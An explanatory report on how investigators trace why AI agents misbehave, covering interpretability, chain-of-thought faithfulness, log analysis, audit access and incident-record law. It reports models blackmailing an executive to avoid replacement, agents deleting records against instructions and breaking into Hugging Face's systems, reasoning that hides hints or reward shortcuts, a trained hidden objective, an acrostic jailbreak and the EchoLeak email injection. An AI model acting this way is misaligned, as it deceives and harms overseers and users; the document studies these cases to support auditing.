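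A graph also shows which features were active, so it is poor at explaining why something didn't happen. Lindsey and colleagues encountered this problem with a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words. The model spelled out the word and began to comply before it refused. The graph showed that the model had assembled the word letter by letter without recognizing the request, but not why it didn't refuse as soon as it had written the word. The researchers compared this with a direct request that the model did refuse. They then activated a feature for requests to make a bomb, and found that this could make the model refuse immediately.

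The retailer would face the same problem if a summary had dropped the manager's ban on deletions. The ban would not appear in a graph of the delete call. An investigator could discover the ban's importance by comparing the call with one from an input that included it, but would first need a reason to try that comparison, which the manager's original message would provide.

Later work has filled some of the gaps. The original method recorded what information attention had moved but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added an explanation of attention to the graphs, which could help show why a model picked one old note out of a long context. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) had already made the basic method available for models with public weights. For other models, an outside investigator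 still depends on the developer. Work published in 2026 was still dealing with the more basic problem that circuits researchers extract for one skill often include parts that serve unrelated skills.

A concept that researchers can read in a model's activity may have no effect on what the model does. The forum post *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* describes a network of about 600,000 parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Simple classifiers could read the digits of the answer from the network's activity perfectly. To find out what the network used, the author moved pieces of activity from one sum into another and checked whether the answer changed. Some pieces had the expected effect, but others that had looked convincing on the examples where the author found them failed on new ones. If researchers found "the archive is full" in the activity of the retailer's agent,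 they would have to test it in the same way before they could say that this was why the agent deleted the records.

### Whether stated reasoning names the cause

The chain of thought is much easier to read. If the agent wrote "The archive is full, so I will delete these records" before making the call, most people would take that as the explanation. Researchers have tested such statements by planting a cause of the model's behavior and checking whether the model mentions it.

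In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought acknowledge what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in six environments where a shortcut earned the reward. The models learned to take the shortcut on more than 99% of prompts, but in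 five of the environments their chains of thought mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These rates depend on the test. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), an earlier study found three reasoning models much more faithful than models that had not learned to reason at length, but it used only hints that invite the model to agree with someone. *Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can use the reasoning to keep watch on the model. Even if every sentence in a chain of thought is accurate, the reader can miss a problem if the model leaves out an important factor.

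Unfaithful reasoning also occurs on ordinary questions, without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies in how models answer such questions. If a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that contradict each other, and gives a different argument each time, at least one of the arguments is probably not what led it to the answer. Models that reason at length did better on this test too, though not perfectly.

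Lindsey and colleagues traced a case of unfaithful reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The trace showed that it had instead worked backward from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to fit. On an easier problem involving the square root of 64, the model did the calculation it described and gave the right answer whatever the user suggested. The same model can therefore describe one calculation accurately and make up another, and the two descriptions may look alike.

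People do something similar. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behavior with a general theory about what causes such behavior. As evidence, they point out that observers who have only heard about a situation tend to name the same causes as the people who were in it.

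A model trained on human writing could produce plausible reasons in the same way. But the shoppers explained their choice afterwards, whereas a chain of thought comes before the action and is part of the input that produces it. The chain of thought can therefore affect what the model does even if it describes the model's internal processing poorly.

### Regenerating the reasoning from a chosen sentence

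Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure this effect in *Thought Branches*. They point out that a model could have written many different chains of thought for the same prompt, so we can learn little from a single one about which sentences mattered. To apply their method, resampling, at the retailer, suppose the agent's reasoning on Tuesday included the sentence "The archive is full."

1. Keep everything up to that sentence and let the model write the rest again, 100 times. This shows how often the agent deletes the records when the sentence is there.
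2. Go back to just before the sentence and let the model write a different one in its place, then continue, again many times.
3. Discard the versions in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one, or the same idea comes back later.
4. Compare how often the agent deletes the records in the two sets.

If an agent deletes records in 92% of runs when its reasoning includes a sentence expressing a particular idea, and in 20% when the idea is absent, the idea had a large effect. If including the sentence "I should finish before morning" changes the deletion rate by only one or two percentage points, the agent probably didn't delete the records to save time, even if its stated reasoning suggests it did.

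The third step is there because models often restate an idea after someone has removed it. Macar and colleagues call the number of removals that an idea survives its resilience. To measure the effect, they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of outcomes:

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*a*) log [*P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*)]

Here *P*(*a*) is how often outcome *a* occurs without the idea, and *Q*(*a*) is how often *a* occurs with it. The divergence is zero if the idea makes no difference.

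Earlier researchers had mostly edited the reasoning by hand. Macar and colleagues compared the two approaches in scenarios where models blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. Sentences of doubt or ethical concern had little effect on the model's actions when a person had written them or they came from another chain of thought, perhaps because they didn't fit the surrounding text. Similar sentences that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. An investigator who tests an agent's reasons with handwritten edits may therefore wrongly conclude that its reasoning doesn't affect its actions.

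### Self-preservation in the blackmail scenario

In Anthropic's simulated company, models that faced replacement often wrote about their own survival before they blackmailed the executive. Macar and colleagues tested whether these statements contributed to the blackmail. For each of four open-weight reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times from every sentence.

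Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost no effect, with a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two outcomes and natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.002 is roughly the difference between blackmail in 60% of runs and in 63%. These statements were also the easiest kind to remove, disappearing after about one to four attempts. Sentences in which the model formed a plan, such as one proposing to threaten the executive with exposure, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are closer to rationalizations than to causes.

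They describe this as a null result, not as proof that the models lack a drive to survive, since the relevant process may not appear in the text. Removing the sentence "My primary goal is survival" also left the threat itself in place. In every resampled run, the emails still announced the shutdown, and the system prompt still told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. The planned replacement could therefore have been an important cause of the blackmail, as Anthropic's own comparisons suggest it sometimes was, even if the model's remarks about it were not.

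### How an unmentioned cause works

Resampling can also help when the reasoning leaves out the real cause. Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a professor's hint often led a model to a wrong answer. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint, had the model continue from there 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

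The more of the reasoning Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so no single sentence accounted for it. The hint had slightly influenced many choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. These models often begin a correction with the word "Wait", which appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. They call this nudged reasoning. In their view, the model is really reasoning, but with a bias it doesn't mention.

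Something similar happened when the model Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant. Only the name on the résumé changed, suggesting a Black woman in some versions and a white man in others. Models almost never mention race or gender in such decisions, but the name affected how often Qwen3-8B made certain points, such as that the applicant was overqualified. On average, these points accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision.

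A reader of one of these chains of thought would find a normal argument about qualifications. To discover the name's influence, they would have to already suspect it and compare many runs with different names. Agents are harder to study this way because their reasoning continues after each tool call. To resample past the retailer's first deletion, the staff would need a copy of the database and the archive as they were on Tuesday night.

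### The auditing game

A harder test is to look for a cause without knowing what it might be. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it.

The objective involved reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues wrote fictional documents about a study that had found odd preferences in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They trained the model on these documents, then rewarded it for satisfying some of the preferences and penalized it for talking about them. The model began to satisfy the other preferences too, such as one for ending a poem with a verse about the poem, without ever being rewarded for them. It had apparently learned the general aim of pleasing reward models.

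Three of the teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included examining features like those in an attribution graph, trying unusual prompts, and searching the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. Because the successful teams also had the data, their success doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough. The data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents that described the preferences outright.

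Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same kind of model and found a feature for these preferences. It was active in all 100 short conversations, whatever the topic, but in only one of 100 when they removed the labels that mark the text as a conversation with an assistant. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would start the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. This strongly supports the model-and-input position, because the cause was a lasting feature of the model and finding it would not have required any customer's records.

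The game also did not test whether auditors need deployment history, because training had put the objective into the weights before anyone used the model. If the teams had investigated the retailer's agent, they could have searched the weights and the training data for three days without finding Thursday's note. A comparable test for deployment history would give several teams the same model, hide the cause in a memory store or a dropped instruction, and let only some of them see the records.

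Researchers have since automated such audits. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when a second agent combined the findings of many investigations. *AuditBench*, a 2026 benchmark, covers 14 kinds of implanted behavior across 56 models, all of it behavior that direct questioning doesn't reveal. The investigating agent did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts, and tools for reading the model's internals helped less. Some of those tools had worked well in separate tests, but the agent didn't turn their results into a correct diagnosis. These results make the internals look less decisive than the original game suggested, though they may partly reflect how well current agents use the tools.

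### The case for interpreting whole runs and systems

Explaining an agent's outputs one at a time may miss a failure that builds up over many steps. Several overlapping groups of researchers at the Vector Institute, an AI research center in Toronto, have made this argument. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) stress that a small mistake early in a plan can affect everything that depends on it. They focus mainly on systems in which specialized agents work together. For example, one agent might divide up a task and save its results in a shared memory, and a second might use them to call an outside service. If that call is wrong, the second agent's computation may show only that it used the saved results correctly.

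A draft position paper from the Vector Institute goes further, claiming that interpretability research "is solving the wrong problem for the agentic era". It argues that researchers should explain plans, sequences of actions and responsibilities, and should build the means to do so into agents from the start. Its proposed ATLIS framework has five layers: monitoring what agents do, tracing circuits inside the model, connecting these circuits to higher-level reasoning, analyzing how agents coordinate, and overseeing safety. Monitoring would run continuously because it takes few resources, while full circuit tracing would be reserved for incidents. The paper thus keeps a role for work on a model's internals but denies that this work is enough.

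An experiment in *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) supports this. An agent running on o4-mini searched for, changed and canceled bookings in 50 airline customer-service tasks. GPT-5 then read each transcript without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and flagged six kinds of problem.

| Problem in the transcript | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
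|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the state of the task | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Acted out of line with the goal | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Departed from its plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Failed to notice or recover from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Chose a poor tool | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 31.6% | 45.2% |

Losing track of the state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Of the runs with this problem, 37.5% succeeded, compared with 73.5% of the others. This fits the idea that an agent can take a series of reasonable-looking steps while its understanding of the bookings becomes less accurate. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs, perhaps because agents recover from such mistakes.

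The sample is small, and the counts are not entirely consistent. The percentages fit 19 failed and 31 successful runs, but the paper elsewhere counts 22 and 28. The data show only that losing track and failure tend to occur together, and a difficult task could cause both, so they don't establish the paper's claim that losing track "reduces success probability by 49%". On a second benchmark, which involved finding information on the web, the agent succeeded in only 2 of 33 tasks, too few successes to compare with the failures.

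A more serious problem with using the study against work on the model's internals is that Chaduvula and colleagues did not trace the agent's own model. They compared transcripts with SHAP and LIME, two older methods that score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. They applied both methods to programs that sorted job advertisements, and SHAP also to a simple formula that predicted an agent's success from the six flags. The study therefore supports reading transcripts but leaves open how much a researcher could learn by tracing the step at which the agent lost track.

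### What better tools could recover

A defender of the model-and-input position can reply that these are early tools. Researchers couldn't explain attention with the March 2025 graphs, but four months later they had begun to explain it. In principle, they could trace every step of a run and follow an error from where it arose to where it did damage. If an agent has lost track of a booking, its mistaken picture of that booking can affect what it does only by having some effect inside the model. With several agents, researchers could trace each one.

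This is a good answer to the claim that interpretability research is working on the wrong problem. Understanding why the retailer's agent followed an old note instead of checking the archive requires an explanation of the model, which a longer transcript won't provide.

But suppose the staff could read everything in the model's activity on both Thursday and Tuesday. They would see how the error message led the agent to write the note on Thursday, and how the note led it to delete the records on Tuesday. They would still need evidence from outside the model to learn whether anyone had edited the note in between, and that the archive was no longer full.

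## What logs and other records let an auditor establish

The retailer's staff can find out whether anyone edited Thursday's note only if some program recorded changes to the memory store. A log is a record that software writes automatically as events happen, usually with the time of each. The transcript of a run is a log, and a company may also log changes to files, permissions or the free space in its archive. An auditor checks an agent's conduct afterwards, often from outside the company, and has to rely on these records and what people remember.

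Much of what researchers know about reading such logs comes from testing agents rather than investigating accidents. Testers usually publish the share of tasks an agent completed but little about how it completed them. Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody should trust these scores without log analysis, which they define as the systematic tracking and analysis of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs.

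### What a pass rate leaves out

An agent's score may not match what it can do, which Kirgis and colleagues call a threat to internal validity. A score can be too high if the agent looks up the answer. Agents working on cybersecurity puzzles have found the answers in online write-ups, and coding agents have copied a bug fix from a later version of the project. A score can also be too low, as when a scoring bug led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks.

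Even an accurate score may not predict how well an agent does real work (external validity). Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench, a widely used coding test. A score can also omit dangerous steps that matter for safety evaluation. An agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a branch of the project.

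The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a misleading score in its own cybersecurity tests. It had given nine models ten attempts at each of 71 puzzles, producing 6,390 transcripts. When the researchers plotted the transcripts' lengths, they noticed that about 30% of one model's were around 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model typically entered these refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in its 710 attempts.

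The pass rate counted all of these attempts as failures, so someone who saw only that number could have concluded that the model couldn't solve puzzles it had never tried. Other models gave up more gradually, calling fewer tools and writing long messages in which they declared the task impossible or asked the user for help. The researchers couldn't tell from the transcripts how many more puzzles these models would have solved if they had kept trying.

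### The airline benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues demonstrate their method on τ-Bench Airline, in which a language model plays a customer and the agent has to change bookings in a database while following the airline's written policy. They score 13 models by pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. The general formula is

pass^*k* = (1/*T*) Σ C(*c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*n*ᵢ, *k*)

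where *T* is the number of tasks, *n*ᵢ is the number of attempts at task *i*, *c*ᵢ is how many of them succeeded, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With five attempts per task and *k* = 5, a task counts only if every attempt succeeded. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has an expected pass^5 of 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

The researchers started with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. They had two language models compare the logs with the policy and the answer key, and then checked every task by hand. They found flaws in half of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading. The average pass^5 was 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks, compared with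 20.8% on all 50.

These averages imply that the agents' pass^5 on the flawed tasks was only about 1.6%, so removing those tasks was sensible. But we can't infer from the corrected score how well the agents would do on repaired versions of them. Looking for flaws mainly where agents fail is also risky, because removing tasks that are merely hard raises the average too. The check by hand reduces this risk, and so does an independent review by researchers at Amazon, who flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the same 25.

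The logs also showed a difference that didn't appear in the pass^5 scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. An airline choosing between them would want to know this, since real customers also ask for refunds they aren't entitled to.

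### From many transcripts to a finding

Suppose the retailer wants to know how often its agents follow outdated notes. Kirgis and colleagues offer four principles for such an analysis, which would work like this:

1. Decide what the analysis is for. If the retailer only wants to find dangerous deletions, a few confirmed cases are enough, and a missed case is worse than a false alarm. If it wants to estimate the effect of outdated notes, both kinds of error matter.
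2. Make sure that the logs contain what the question requires. Nobody can tell whether an agent disobeyed an instruction without the full set of instructions.
3. Write down exactly what counts as following an outdated note, and test the labels against human judgment, preferably on transcripts that nobody used to write the definition.
4. Compare how often the behavior occurs in good and bad outcomes, and make causal claims only if there is an experiment to support them.

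To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, say that the agent had an outdated note in 20 of 200 runs, and made an unwanted deletion in 8 of those 20 and in 9 of the other 180. The risk ratio is (8/20) / (9/180) = 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, so unwanted deletions were eight times as common with an outdated note. This doesn't establish that the notes caused the deletions, because the agent may both write more notes and make more mistakes in busy weeks. To find out, the retailer would have to rerun some of the jobs without the notes.

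### Whether reading logs is necessary

Kirgis and colleagues argue that building better benchmarks is not enough, because no designer can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. This is convincing, but their study only partly supports it. Someone could have found the nine conflicts between the answer key and the policy by comparing the two documents before any agent attempted the tasks.

How an agent passes a test matters even to someone who cares only about outcomes, because the test is supposed to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. An agent that passed by looking up the answer will not succeed at a company where nobody has published one.

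Critics also point out that people often use language models to read the logs, which may bring back the same problems of reliability and cost. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one kind of behavior in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. Their results suggest that models are good at listing possibly flawed tasks for people to check, but not at making the final count. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 flawed tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 but also flagged 9 sound ones.

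The claim that log analysis is necessary seems too strong for some of what testers want to know. In an example from the paper, an agent considers deceiving its testers but answers honestly, so the outcome is the same as if it had never considered deception. A transcript can reveal the difference if the agent wrote the thought down, although models often leave out what influenced them. But testers could also tell an agent that a high score will count against it and see whether its score falls, without reading any transcripts. An auditor asking what happened in a particular past run needs a record of that run, because new runs can show only what the agent tends to do.

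### Matching records to possible causes

An auditor who uses logs in an investigation needs to know which records help to identify which causes. The main practical contribution of Ezell and colleagues is a list of the records that would help to identify each of their three groups of causes: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. An auditor can find contextual factors in a user's prompt or the text of a web page, and system factors in training documents and records of changes to the scaffold. Chains of thought, the agent's actions and the times of events are relevant to all three groups.

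In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The public advisories describe this flaw, but they don't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognized them as hostile and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's chain of thought. They would also need a history of Copilot's defenses to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

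The framework draws less on the upper two levels of aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), supervision and the wider organization, than on the lower ones. Its list of factors includes a tool with excessive access, but omits a manager who fails to review permissions and a rule that allows 412 deletions without approval. Someone using the framework at the retailer should therefore add the company's own records. The table includes these records, on the assumption that each is complete and fits the facts of the example.

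| Record | What it would rule out | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's transcript | The agent tried to archive the records and the call failed | Who wrote the note |
| Thursday's transcript and the memory store's edit history | An employee wrote or changed the note | Whether the note was still true on Tuesday |
| The archive's storage log | The archive was still full on Tuesday | Why nobody removed the note |
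| Change logs for the model and scaffold | An update since the previous Tuesday changed the agent | Whether the model had always been likely to follow such notes |
| Permission history | The agent gave itself permission to delete | Why nobody withdrew the permission |
| Approval log | A person approved the deletions | Whether anyone had considered a lower limit than 500 |

An auditor needs more than one row to explain the deletions. They need the edit history to tell an honest mistake by the agent from sabotage by an employee, and the storage log to see that the note was outdated.

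### When the record is incomplete

An empty log rules something out only to the extent that the log would have recorded it. Suppose the staff think there is a 10% chance that somebody changed the note between Thursday and Tuesday, and the edit history contains no change. If it catches 98% of changes, the probability that someone changed the note falls to

(0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90) ≈ 0.002

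or about 0.2%. If a fault had switched off logging for half of that time, so that the history would catch only half of all changes, the probability would still be about 5%. The staff would see the same empty page in both cases.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting Anthropic meant only for internal use turned off its biological weapons filters on the platforms where contractors rate its models. The same setting stopped the company from logging the affected traffic for review. This lasted for eleven months, until April 2026, and anyone who looked only at the review logs during that time would have found nothing wrong. The traffic consisted of chats rather than agents' runs, and Anthropic could search it later because the raw transcripts survived.

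A transcript can also contain more than the model received. In UK AISI's tests, the scaffold passed earlier messages back to the model, but not its earlier reasoning. At step 40, the model would not receive its reasoning from step 3, though an auditor reading the transcript might assume it did. To reconstruct a step, the auditor needs the exact input the scaffold sent at that step.

### Reasons

Even a complete log rarely shows why something happened, so an auditor also has to question the company's staff. To investigate the agent itself, UK AISI suggests going beyond reading transcripts and asking whether a given behavior caused an outcome, and what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at a particular message.

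The forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* argues that a bad action alone does not establish that a model is misaligned, that is, pursuing aims its developers did not intend. When researchers have looked further into alarming behavior, they have largely found benign explanations. The post calls for more work on "model forensics", the investigation that should follow once someone has caught a bad action. This is a good reason not to treat a log of a bad action as proof of misalignment, though the next case may not be benign.

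An auditor can change the agent's situation and observe what it does. In a large study that did this, UK AISI found that stronger incentives to misbehave led to more unsanctioned behavior on average. Clarifying or otherwise changing the instructions had an effect of comparable size. UK AISI concluded that earlier one-off cases partly reflected genuine misalignment in those situations. Both kinds of cause may therefore contribute to a single incident, and an auditor would need new runs to estimate their relative importance.

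### More records than anyone can read

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search what people had typed in the affected chats, according to The Next Web. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from tests of the models' safety. Staff read those 62 and another 30 from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

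The reassurance depends on how many dangerous conversations Claude failed to flag. Staff could check this by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations, but a small sample can miss rare misuse. If 1% of those conversations involved misuse, a sample of 300 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So staff could find no misuse in 300 conversations even if the rate were about 1%, which would be 1.33 million out of 133 million exchanges.

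False alarms are also a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 9 of the 25 sound airline tasks, or 36%. At that rate, if 10,000 transcripts included 10 genuine incidents, people would have to read about 3,600 harmless ones. A narrower question should produce fewer false alarms, and UK AISI got more reliable results by scanning one message at a time than by scanning whole transcripts. It paid about £300 to check 90 failed attempts for ten kinds of statement. Checking all 6,390 transcripts at that price would cost about £21,000, or somewhat less because successful attempts tend to be shorter.

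A model that analyzes an agent's reasoning may also treat that reasoning as accurate. METR's chief scientist called the AI analysis in the Hugging Face investigation "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (2026). The model therefore needs evidence from outside the agent's account, such as the storage log, to compare with what the agent wrote.

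### Protecting records and the people in them

Agents may be able to alter or hide records of what they did. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect monitoring tools the way they protect security-critical systems.

Companies also have good reasons not to keep everything. The retailer's transcripts may include customers' names, addresses and complaints. If a customer asks the company to erase their data, a full transcript of the erasure could preserve the details the customer wanted deleted. Ezell and colleagues therefore distinguish what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep in case investigators ask for it. A report could contain a redacted log, the model version and a description of the tools. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs, with times and anonymized user identifiers, for a limited period that it could extend after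 an incident.

When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic normally stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Under some customers' agreements, it stored nothing by default. Logs kept for 30 days would include Thursday's transcript, but not the run in spring for which the company had granted the permission. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or would be more serious, for example when agents can make purchases. It would be reasonable to do the same when agents can delete customer records.

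### What auditors can ask to see

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that many audits gave auditors too little access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access adds the system's weights and internal activity. The paper also argued for "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor who knows how a developer built a system can choose better tests and check whether the developer's claims about it are well founded.

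The auditing game gives this argument some support, because the only team that failed was limited to exchanging messages with the model. For an agent, "outside the box" has to include the company that runs it, because the retailer keeps its permission history and approval rule in its own files, and the model's developer may never have seen them.

After the Hugging Face attack, METR published a proposal on July 28, 2026 for how independent researchers could investigate models' tendencies to act in certain ways. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should find out what "motives" lay behind the behavior and how training and deployment produced them. They should also ask whether the agent deceived people, colluded with copies of itself, or would have done something worse in other circumstances.

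METR asks for access of several kinds:

- **The models:** Investigators could run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations.
- **Complete transcripts or environments:** They could reconstruct what led up to the important steps.
- **Staff:** They could ask about decisions that no log explains.
- **Training data:** They could use a language model to search for similar incidents during training, and so find out whether the developer had rewarded them.

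For stronger evidence about training, METR suggests ablation: training a model without part of the data and comparing its behavior. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests doing narrower ones first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

METR's list suits agents much better than an audit of the model alone. It still concentrates on what the models are disposed to do, because METR wants to know whether the same thing could happen again elsewhere. The retailer would learn more from the edit history of one file than from a search of the training data. An investigator following the list could obtain that file as part of the environment, but would have to think to ask for its earlier versions.

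### Who decides on access

The company under investigation has usually decided how much outsiders can see. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, limited it to events from one week, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. A limit on dates restricts which causes investigators can find. If the retailer let an auditor examine only Tuesday's records, the auditor would find the note but not the error behind it or the engineer's repair.

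Auditors' access is improving at some companies. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. They can publish without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions of customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

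This arrangement is still voluntary, as are those other companies have promised. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what evaluators see and publish. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already does business, as its first "embedded evaluator" and will pay for its work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

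Even an evaluator without such dealings may hold back in order to be invited again. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships with companies affected both the design of its pilot and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim. The report also omits some supporting details without telling readers. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers of such a report can't treat the absence of a criticism as evidence that there was nothing to criticize.

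### Legal duties to keep and share records

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. In the Act's terms, a provider develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
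| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, monitor the system, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them |

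The deadline in Article 73 is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Data protection law can change the six-month periods. A provider must also give its logs to a competent authority that makes a reasoned request, but this doesn't give independent researchers a right to see them.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27 and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 73 also concerns high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates.

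Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. For most uses, it does not require the log to contain every input or the model's chain of thought, so a company could comply and still be unable to reconstruct an agent's context at a given step. Article 73 helps investigators by barring a provider that has not yet informed the authorities from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the retailer's staff removed the note and updated the scaffold on Wednesday morning without saving copies, they would destroy what was needed to rerun Tuesday's job.

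That rule would probably not apply to the retailer, because an agent that tidies a customer database is unlikely to count as high-risk. The EU's data protection law might matter more. Accidental destruction of personal data can be a data breach, and a company has to document the facts of a breach, its effects and the company's response.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. American law is more limited. Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained to The Indian Express that reporting incidents such as the Hugging Face attack is still voluntary, which is largely true at the federal level.

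California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But the law defines these incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a developer might not have to report that its agent broke into another company's systems. The report needs only a short description and a few facts, so developers don't have to include the logs. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require developers to report safety incidents, within 72 hours.

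A less prominent rule in California's employment regulations covers more of the records. Since October 2025, employers have had to keep for four years the data that automated systems use or produce in employment decisions. The retailer would have to keep such data if its agent screened job applicants in California, but the rule does not cover an agent that deletes customer records.

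## A worked case: the investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers read the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI. The researchers had far more to read than the retailer's staff would, but they couldn't run the same model again, which is the easiest thing for the staff to do.

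### The attack

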